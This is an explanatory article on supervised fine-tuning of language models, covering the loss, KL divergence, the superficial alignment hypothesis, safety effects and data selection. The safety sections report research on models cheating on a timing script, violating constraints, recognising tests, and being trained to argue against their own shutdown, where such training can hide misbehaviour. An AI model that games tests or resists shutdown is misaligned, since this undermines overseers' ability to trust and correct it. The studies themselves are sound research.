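# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations as an alignment step: what it achieves, how it overfits and drifts, and why models are trained on their own samples

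## How supervised fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. Developers usually apply it to a model already trained on a very large body of text, as the first step in turning it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. "Instruction tuning" and "instruction fine-tuning" mean much the same thing.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Pretraining trains the model on one task, predicting the next token, over trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

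A pretrained model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. The RLHF Book chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then a question about Italy. This is a sensible prediction, since a page with one quiz question often has more. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the same problem in GPT-3, which could perform many tasks if the user engineered the prompt carefully, but had been trained only to predict the next word of Internet text.

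OpenAI's remedy set the order of stages that most developers still follow: demonstrations of good answers, then human rankings of the model's outputs, then reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model on its own sampled answers, weighted by a reward. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) document each stage of training a recent open model. They pretrained it on 7.1 trillion tokens, continued on about 100 billion tokens of selected science and reasoning text, and extended the length of input it can handle. They then used SFT on about 2.9 million examples, preference training on 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, RL on instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them, and a last stage in which teacher models scored the model's own answers. Some developers depart from this order. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of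 Foundation Models, describes a flagship model that went through RL first and SFT last, with the SFT aimed at remaining gaps, such as unfamiliar formats of agent software. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a version of OLMo 3 that went to RL without any SFT. Because the order varies, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning in question, and it may already have had other post-training.

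### Demonstrations and the loss

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer for the model to imitate, such as "What is the capital of France?" paired with "The capital of France is Paris." The answer may come from a person or another model. Before training, a chat template turns the pair into one string of tokens, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant. Many demonstrations also begin with a system message, which contains general instructions for the assistant.

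When someone uses the finished assistant, the application supplies everything up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still continues the text from there, but SFT has changed which continuations are likely after that marker. This change can happen quickly. RLHF Book suggests an exercise with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a small set of demonstrations called No Robots. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives concise answers and stops.

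Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicts the demonstrated answer. Write x for the prompt, y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the answer, and π for the model's probabilities. The SFT loss for one demonstration is

L = − Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the answer tokens t = 1, …, T.

A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, so L also equals − ln π(y | x), and lowering the loss means raising the probability of that exact answer.

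Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss formula as pretraining, but on different data and with the prompt left out of the sum, which practitioners call masking. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the example of a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens. Without masking, about 95 per cent of the terms in the loss would concern the prompt, and training would mostly teach the model to reproduce users' questions and template text. With masking, the model still processes the prompt as input and learns how it bears on the answer. The end marker normally stays in the loss so that the model learns to stop.

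In longer conversations, developers have to choose whether the loss covers every assistant reply or only the last one, with the rest as context. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) shows current practice for agents, which call outside tools such as a search engine or a command line. The loss covers the assistant's replies and tool calls, while the user's instructions and the tools' output are masked. The model is trained on the calls because it will have to write them itself, whereas the environment will supply the results.

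### One update

For each position, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The direction of the update follows from the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's logit, which is the token's predicted probability minus its target. The target is 1 for the token that the demonstrator wrote and 0 for every other token. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) use this formula to compare variants of SFT in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*.

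For the first token of the answer about France, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives "What" a probability of 0.70, "The" 0.20 and "Paris" 0.10. The demonstration begins with "The", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The derivatives are 0.70 for "What", 0.20 − 1 = −0.80 for "The", and 0.10 for "Paris". Training moves each score against its derivative. With a step size of 1, the score of "The" rises by 0.80, while the scores of "What" and "Paris" fall by 0.70 and 0.10. Softmax then gives "The" a probability of 0.50, "What" 0.39 and "Paris" about 0.10, and the loss falls to 0.69.

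All the scores come from the same weights, of which there may be billions, so a real update cannot change the scores one by one. The training software calculates how each weight affects the loss, averages over a batch of demonstrations, and changes every weight slightly. The learning rate controls the size of these changes. Developers usually set it well below its pretraining value. RLHF Book reports a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining OLMo 2 and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for its SFT. One full pass through the demonstrations is called an epoch. Because the same weights also produce the answers to every other prompt, an update can change answers on subjects that no demonstration covers.

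The formula also shows which tokens change the model most. If the model already gives the demonstrator's token a probability of 0.99, the derivative for that token is only −0.01, and the update is tiny. At a probability of 0.01, the derivative is −0.99. Demonstrations therefore change the model most where it gave their wording a low probability, whether the facts or only the phrasing made that wording unlikely. The update also lowered the score of "Paris", although it would have been a good first word of an answer. Xie and colleagues point out that the standard loss treats the observed token as the only right one at every position, even though most prompts allow several correct phrasings and lines of reasoning.

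### Whose words come before the next token

During training, the input at each position contains the demonstrator's earlier tokens, regardless of what the model would have generated. This is called teacher forcing, and it means the model's own generation "never enters the loss" (*Controllable AI*, 2026). Suppose the model gives "Lyon" a high probability where the demonstration has "Paris". The loss at that position is large, but the input at the next position still contains "Paris", so the model continues predicting from a correct sentence.

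When the model is in use, no demonstrator corrects its text. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so if the model has written "Lyon", it has to continue from "Lyon". *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls this mismatch between training and use by its usual name, exposure bias. The demonstrations don't show how to continue after the model's own mistakes, so errors can build up over a long answer.

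Researchers borrow the term "policy" from RL for the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data are answers from any other source. SFT on a fixed dataset normally uses off-policy data, though one can compute the same loss on answers from any source.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models, with one to eight billion parameters, on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, which are clearly off-policy. In another experiment, they had each small model generate its own answers before training, then trained it on the correct ones. These answers are on-policy only for the first update, because after that the model's weights differ from the ones that generated them. Chen and colleagues also tried generating new answers at the start of each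 epoch, which they call approximately on-policy. Whether data is on-policy is therefore a matter of degree, and a dataset can become more off-policy as training goes on.

### The two directions of KL divergence

To say how far one policy lies from another, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the answers to a prompt,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)], summed over all answers y.

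The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order of the distributions matters because the sum weights each answer by its probability under p, the one named first.

SFT turns out to minimise one of these divergences. Let d be the demonstrator's distribution over answers. The average SFT loss on a prompt is − Σ d(y) ln π(y). Adding and subtracting Σ d(y) ln d(y) gives

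average SFT loss = KL(d, π) + H(d),

where H(d) = − Σ d(y) ln d(y) is the entropy of the demonstrator, a measure of how varied the demonstrator's own answers are. Training changes π and leaves d alone, so H(d) is a constant, and whatever lowers the loss lowers KL(demonstrator, model) by the same amount. Chen and colleagues describe the identity as widely known. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) adds the step from tokens to answers: the token losses sum to the loss on the whole sequence, so training token by token serves the same end.

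The forward KL divergence is KL(demonstrator, model), and the reverse is KL(model, demonstrator). Suppose the demonstrator writes either of two answers, half the time each, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL is then 1.61 nats and the reverse KL 0.64. As the model's probability for the less likely answer approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. A model trained on the forward KL therefore has to spread its probability over everything the demonstrator writes, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls mode covering. A model trained on the reverse KL can settle on one of the demonstrator's answers with only a modest penalty. The penalty becomes large when the model writes things the demonstrator would hardly ever write.

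The two directions also need different data. The forward KL is an average over the demonstrator's answers, and a fixed dataset provides a sample of those. The reverse KL is an average over the model's own answers, so minimising it requires an on-policy method, which generates new answers as the model changes and scores them. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) contrasts SFT in this respect with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own answers token by token. Chen and colleagues show that RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model also minimises a reverse KL, but with an ideal policy in place of the demonstrator. That policy is the base model with its probabilities reweighted towards high-reward answers.

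The equation assumes that the data show the demonstrator's whole distribution, but most datasets have only one answer per prompt. A distribution estimated from that one answer gives it all the probability, so H(d) is zero and the loss reaches its minimum only when the model also gives the answer a probability of 1. This happens even if the demonstrator might have written the answer in twenty different ways.

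The term "forward KL" can also mean different things in different papers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses KL divergence to predict forgetting, and its "forward KL" is KL(base, new), the divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned one, which doesn't involve the demonstrator. It is safest to name both distributions in order.

### A worked example with four answers

Suppose that a base model can give four answers to a prompt. It gives a wrong answer with probability 0.50, and three correct ones with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The demonstrator always writes the last of these. Training on the demonstrations until the model copies them perfectly leaves it with a probability of 1 for the fourth answer and 0 for the rest. Its divergence from the base is

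KL(new, base) = 1 × ln (1 / 0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

In the opposite direction, KL(base, new) is infinite, because the copy gives no probability at all to answers that the base writes 95 per cent of the time. (Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so for a real model the figure would be large but finite.)

One alternative to the perfect copy drops the base model's wrong answer and keeps its three correct answers in their old proportions. Another gets halfway to the copy by taking probability from the other correct answers and leaving the wrong answer's probability unchanged.

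| Policy | Probabilities of the four answers | Share correct | SFT loss | KL(new, base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 50% | 3.00 | 0 |
| Perfect copy of the demonstrator | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 100% | 0 | 3.00 |
| Only the correct answers, in the base's proportions | 0, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Halfway copy that keeps the wrong answer | 0.50, 0, 0, 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.15 |

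The policy in the third row is always correct, and its KL(new, base) is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This is the smallest value possible for an always-correct policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers achieves this minimum. Yet the policy's SFT loss is 2.30, far worse than the 0.69 of the halfway copy, which is wrong half the time. The SFT loss measures agreement with the demonstrator's choice of answer, so it reflects correctness only to the extent that the demonstrator's answers are correct.

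SFT also doesn't limit the distance. If the base model had given the fourth answer a probability of 0.001, a model that copied that answer perfectly would be 6.9 nats away. Real answers are long, and the distance adds up over their tokens. If the base model gives each token of a 200-token demonstration a probability of 0.9, no single token is surprising, but a model that always reproduces the demonstration is about 21 nats from the base model on that prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues accordingly say that SFT can take a model arbitrarily far from where it started, depending on who wrote the answers.

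A large distance from the base is not a fault in itself. The example counts three answers as equally correct, but the developers may have asked for the fourth because only it is polite or declines a dangerous part of the request. In that case the policy in the third row, though close to the base, would produce that answer only one time in ten.

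## What training on demonstrations achieves for alignment

OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT, a family of models it made from GPT-3, by asking people which answers they preferred at each stage of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the results, which separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the rankings that came afterwards.

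About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some that the contractors made up. The contractors later compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Plain GPT-3 came last. It did much better with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the request. SFT on the demonstrations did better than few-shot prompting, and RL based on the contractors' rankings did better than SFT.

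The gain from the rankings was large. The contractors preferred the final model's answers to those of the largest SFT model about 73 per cent of the time. In the same paper, the final model also won 85 per cent of comparisons against plain GPT-3 and 71 per cent against prompted GPT-3, but these rates don't measure what SFT achieved alone.

Ouyang and colleagues also used SFT to train GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, with about a million examples from each. Each model was trained on more than 70 times as many examples as the model trained on the contractors' demonstrations, but the FLAN model won only 30 per cent of comparisons against it and the T0 model 27 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to the choice of tasks. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only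 about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 per cent. The effect of SFT therefore depended heavily on whether the demonstrations resembled the requests the model would get.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few demonstrations would be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training or RL. Three quarters of the demonstrations came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote most of the rest, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

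Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65 per cent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The figure was 58 per cent against Google's Bard, 46 per cent against Anthropic's Claude and 43 per cent against GPT-4, which means they preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 per cent. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that the researchers had trained on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 machine-written examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers by hand and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

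Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model can continue the question about the capital of France as a quiz page, a forum thread or a direct answer. On this view, SFT makes one of those formats the default. Zhou and colleagues added that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of demonstrations should be enough.

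The human comparisons support the corollary better than the hypothesis itself. The workers liked the answers of a model with little fine-tuning, but they were choosing between open-ended answers with no objective score, so their choices don't show whether more fine-tuning would have taught the model new abilities.

LIMA's results on harmful requests were also mixed. The training set contained 13 demonstrations of refusing such a request, wholly or in part, and explaining why. The model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the bad intent was implicit. These figures are rough because there were so few prompts, but they suggest that a model can learn to refuse from a handful of examples and still often fail to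 recognise when it should.

### Format and ability

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with known answers. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, and 46.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K instead.

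They also had GPT-4o choose between the two copies' answers, using the same instructions as in the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4 per cent of cases, the maths copy's in 0.24 per cent and neither in the rest, even though the LIMA copy was wrong far more often. On a second task, with questions that need several facts in sequence, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model. Preference comparisons can therefore sometimes reflect ability, but someone who has only a win rate can't tell whether it does.

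To find out what improves as the number of demonstrations grows, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned copies on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall with more data. Across several tasks and model families, accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D,

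P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Every doubling of the data thus multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, for instance, twice as many examples would raise an accuracy of 40 per cent to about 46 per cent.

Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. A defender could reply that the model already had the ability after pretraining, and that the extra demonstrations only made it use that ability more reliably. The dispute is hard to settle because Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats".

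Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given access to θ.

The pretrained model's weights don't count towards the program's length, but anything used to adapt the model does, such as a prompt, training examples or additional weights. In this version, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

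The programs can be short because the model compresses the text they contain. Arithmetic coding can store a text to which the model assigns probability p in about −log₂ p bits. This is the loss from the previous section, converted from nats to bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 nats and takes about 4.3 bits. Demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability therefore add little to the length of the program.

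Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, to 72.2 per cent. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Following instructions took more information. The models needed a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether responses meet requirements that software can check.

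Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that accuracy keeps rising with more demonstrations. They argue that the last few points of accuracy may need a lot of information even when a good score needs very little, so their definition includes the target score. Their measurements are upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. They also couldn't measure how long a program would have to be without the pretrained model, so half of the comparison in the hypothesis remains a plausible assumption.

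The length of the program is also an incomplete guide to how much SFT matters for alignment. An instruction to refuse every request and one to comply with every request each take only a few bytes, but they produce opposite behaviour. So SFT may change important behaviour even if it adds little information.

Measurements inside the network also leave open whether SFT changes only surface style. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models with one to 32 billion parameters before and after SFT. The middle layers changed little and the last layers, closest to the output, changed most, which suggests a change of style. But when they trained only the middle layers, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 37.5 per cent of GSM8K problems, against 28 per cent with the usual method of updating every layer. The layers that change most in ordinary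 SFT were therefore not the best ones to train for mathematical ability.

The division between format and ability is clearest when RL follows SFT on tasks whose answers a program can check. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, put errors into GSM8K solutions and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on them. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. The model solved 43.6 per cent of problems after SFT on the original solutions and 13.8 per cent after SFT on solutions that all contained errors. After RL, both versions solved about 60 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for RL without any SFT.

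Misra and colleagues then reduced the demonstrations to little more than layout. Each was three lines long and contained a false sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Eight of these, followed by RL, brought the model to 69 per cent, more than the correct solutions achieved. Eight similar examples with true sums brought it to 61 per cent, so part of the difference may be chance. For this one small model and set of problems, SFT evidently contributed the format and RL the correct reasoning. RL could undo the errors because each problem has a known answer. Faults in demonstrations of how an assistant should behave are harder to correct later, because most questions about behaviour have no known answer.

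### Which stage sets a model's safety behaviour

SFT seems to teach more than format. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in June 2026, describes an experiment that suggests SFT, more than the later stages of training, determines whether a model helps with a dangerous request or cheats on a task. The team applied only SFT, with Gemini's usual data, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages.

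The tests covered quite different kinds of behaviour:

- In one benchmark, the models could reach a performance target by violating a constraint.
- Another set of prompts posed ethical dilemmas, and an automated rater counted wrong decisions and signs that the model recognised the situation as a test.
- The safety tests measured unsafe answers to harmful requests, and also refusals of harmless requests that merely look harmful.
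- In a programming task, the model had to optimise a solution against a timing script that it could not edit, and the rater counted cheating.
- The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users and rated their reasoning and answers for a list of behaviours.

The SFT-only models and the production models had very similar scores throughout. The team had not expected this, and they concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. They don't extend the claim to other model families, and they say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

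The experiment can't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed, because both models it compares have had SFT. Separating the two would require scoring the pretrained models without SFT, which a reader of the post asked about. Another reader suggested that Google's safety training with RL might be ineffective, in which case other developers could get a different result. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* found that the model that writes the demonstrations can transfer some of its traits, so SFT may also pass on the effects of earlier RL.

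*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier academic study, reached a similar conclusion with open models and a very different measure. The researchers tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters expressed during training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The paper defines "values" as the average shares of these three stances, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning.

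The stances changed early in SFT and moved toward those in the training data. WildChat, one of the datasets, contains real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, and 72 per cent of its relevant answers were neutral. SFT on it raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, where 67 per cent of relevant answers were supportive, raised the supportive share by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the change in stances was unintended.

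Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two popular datasets and three algorithms. The stances from SFT mostly persisted, but the paper's description of the further change as minimal understates it for some topics. On climate change, the supportive share moved by 20 points with one algorithm and 27 with another, more than Alpaca had moved it on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues found a likely reason in the standard datasets, where the better and the worse answer usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the model gets little information about which stance to prefer. They therefore generated pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, increased the model's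 support for immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, DPO shifted the model only part of the way towards opposition. A second algorithm, PPO, hardly changed the stances in either direction because it penalises the KL divergence from the SFT model. With a smaller penalty, it changed them more.

SFT therefore doesn't permanently set a model's values. They tend to persist because the usual later stages contain little that would change them, and sometimes include a penalty for changing them. The same may be true of Gemini, but Google hasn't published enough about its later training to tell.

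### Teaching traits with documents and demonstrations

Because SFT influences Gemini's behaviour so much, the same Google DeepMind team tried using it to instil particular traits in Gemini 3 Flash. They listed the traits in a short document. Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated situations in which each trait would matter and turned them into user prompts. It answered each prompt with the relevant part of the document in its system message, then revised the answer in a separate conversation to fit the trait more naturally. The team removed the system message before training so that Gemini 3 Flash would learn to show the trait without the instruction.

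They combined this with an earlier stage called midtraining, which uses documents instead of conversations. The documents were made-up forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers that describe a world in which Gemini already has the traits.

The demonstrations answered single questions from people who needed difficult advice, and the team chose tests that look different. In one, the model plays a therapist to a client whose delusions escalate over several turns. In others, it works with tools and faces a conflict between its goal and a rule, or a threat to its autonomy. In the last, another model spends five turns trying to make it violate a trait, adapting its strategy each time. SFT on the demonstrations brought mild to significant improvements on all of these tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from SFT. General abilities changed little.

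Training on the documents was much better than SFT alone at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about important values. But the first models that improved this way didn't reliably show the traits in conversation. The team also spent many weeks getting midtraining to work at all, and the models suffered severe losses of ability along the way. Demonstrations are therefore a good place to start for a developer who wants to change behaviour.

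Training on documents worked less well for OpenAI. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), its researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that choose well. They trained a second copy on documents about AI systems that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL for reasoning, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On tests with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly. On some conversational tests, even the documents about bad behaviour improved the model. Several things could explain the difference from Google's result, including that OpenAI's documents were about fictional systems rather than the model itself, and that no demonstrations of the same behaviour followed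 them.

Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that demonstrations can also fail to generalise. It trained Claude to act well in dilemmas similar to those in a test called agentic misalignment. Claude's score on that test improved, but its results on separate automated audits did not. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training had broader effects when it used documents about the principles Anthropic has set for Claude, stories about admirable AI systems, or simple conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical problem. Google's demonstrations were of this last kind. A developer who wants to know what SFT has achieved should therefore include tests that resemble the demonstrations as little as possible.

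### What demonstrations leave out

A demonstration contains no example of what to avoid. The loss treats every response other than the demonstrated one as wrong, whether it is good or harmful, so it gives the model no information about which responses are harmful. A demonstration also doesn't show when a behaviour stops being appropriate. Google's team found this when they wrote demonstrations of the model asking for clarification of vague requests. Each was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team's explanation is that with too many examples of the form "in situation X, do Y", a model can lower its loss by always doing Y.

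The same team tried to remedy this by adding a bad answer to each demonstration. They generated the bad answers by leaving the trait out of the system message, and trained on the pairs with a variant of DPO, because ordinary DPO had mostly made the bad answers less likely without making the good ones more likely. The results were sometimes slightly better than those of SFT, but not consistently, and the training was harder to keep stable, so they decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Bad examples may help more in other settings, as in Bhatia's experiment, where the two answers differed on exactly the point at issue.

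A single demonstration doesn't rank the other acceptable answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine provides 36 comparisons. Most of those answers came from the SFT models, so the rankings covered mistakes the models made, whereas the demonstrations only showed what the contractors would have written. Both differences probably contributed to the final model's 73 per cent win rate over SFT, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

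A model trained on demonstrations may learn what a good answer looks like without gaining the ability to produce one. The loss gives no extra weight to the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right, so a model can lower it a good deal by adopting the usual phrases and layout. This is consistent with the maths experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, where 100 examples were enough for the model to learn the format but most of its reasoning errors remained. Imitation can also improve ability, but in these experiments that took demonstrations of the skill itself. The model solved far more problems after training on 1,000 worked solutions than on 1,000 general demonstrations, and only a test with known answers revealed the difference.

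## Choosing the demonstrations

As Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) point out in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, good prompts are harder to collect than answers, so developers often reuse existing prompts and generate new answers. They must then decide who should write the answers, how many demonstrations to include, how varied to make them and which to leave out.

### Who writes the answers

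The answers can come from people, a stronger model or the model being trained. People can follow detailed instructions about how the assistant should behave, as OpenAI's contractors did, and their answers don't pass on another model's habits. But writing answers by hand is slow and expensive. A stronger model can write a very large number of good answers cheaply, though its style may be far from that of the model being trained, and it may pass on unwanted behaviour. Answers from the model being trained are closest to what it already does, but they contain its mistakes.

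De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, measured part of this trade-off. They taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student, to show concern for animal welfare and, separately, to argue against its own shutdown. In both experiments GPT-4.1 wrote the original answers, and then either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the trait more strongly, while the student's own rewrites preserved more of the student's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the GPQA score, but rewrites by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model preserved it about as well as the student's own. The damage therefore seems to depend on how far the text is from the student's usual style, and using a larger model from the same family may be a good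 compromise.

### Perplexity and fit

Perplexity puts a number on this distance. It is the exponential of the average loss per token,

perplexity = exp(L / T),

where L is the SFT loss on an answer and T is its number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. An answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.6. If the last probability were 0.01, the perplexity would be 5.0, so a single surprising word can matter a lot in a short answer.

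Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, tested whether the base model's perplexity on a dataset predicts how much fine-tuning on that dataset will help. They fine-tuned 12 base models, each with about seven billion parameters, on ten English datasets covering general instructions, code, maths and older language tasks. They usually took 1,000 examples from each dataset. By also varying the amount of data and the training method, they produced 1,070 models, and they scored these on 12 benchmarks.

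For many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity brought larger improvements. Perplexity predicted the improvement better than topic similarity between the training data and the benchmark did, and the average length of the examples correlated only modestly with the results. Topic still mattered somewhat. Maths data helped most on maths, and FLAN lowered most scores but raised the one on Natural Questions, a question set that FLAN includes.

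This evidence is a correlation across ten datasets that differ in many ways besides perplexity. The low-perplexity datasets may also have been cleaner or better written. The study also covers only models of about seven billion parameters. Harada and colleagues note that perplexity depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the answers. Their method, GRAPE, has three steps:

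1. Collect several good answers to each prompt, from existing datasets or from a variety of models.
2. Have the base model compute the probability of each answer, and keep the most probable one or ones.
3. Run ordinary SFT on the answers that remain.

The second step only requires the model to read the answers, so it is cheap. (The rule as they state it uses the probability of the whole answer, which tends to favour short ones. Perplexity corrects for length.)

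The prompts in the first experiment were about 80,800 reasoning and coding problems from the UltraInteract dataset. Several models, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B, wrote additional answers, about ten times as many as there were problems, and the researchers removed those with a wrong result. The table gives average scores on maths and coding tests after one epoch. Every row except the third uses the same number of answers per prompt.

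| Answers used for training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| All from Llama 3.1 405B | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| Most probable for the base model | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

All four models did better when trained on the best-fitting answers than on the strongest teacher's answers, or on three times as much data that fit less well. Some of the difference may come from format, however. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer a maths benchmark with a program, it scored 11.2 per cent after training on the larger set and 39.2 per cent with GRAPE. When it could reason in words, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 25.5 and 34.8 per cent.

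The pattern held on the training data for two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, whose datasets share many prompts but have different answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 30.8 when trained on the least probable answers, 32.8 on random ones and 35.9 on the most probable ones. It scored 33.2 when trained on all 1.58 million available examples, 4.5 times as many as GRAPE selected.

A model's own answers fit it well, but they aren't always the best training data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, sampled solutions from the result and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average score of 29.4, compared with 36.8 from training on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions. Methods that sample new answers in rounds include various measures to prevent this loss.

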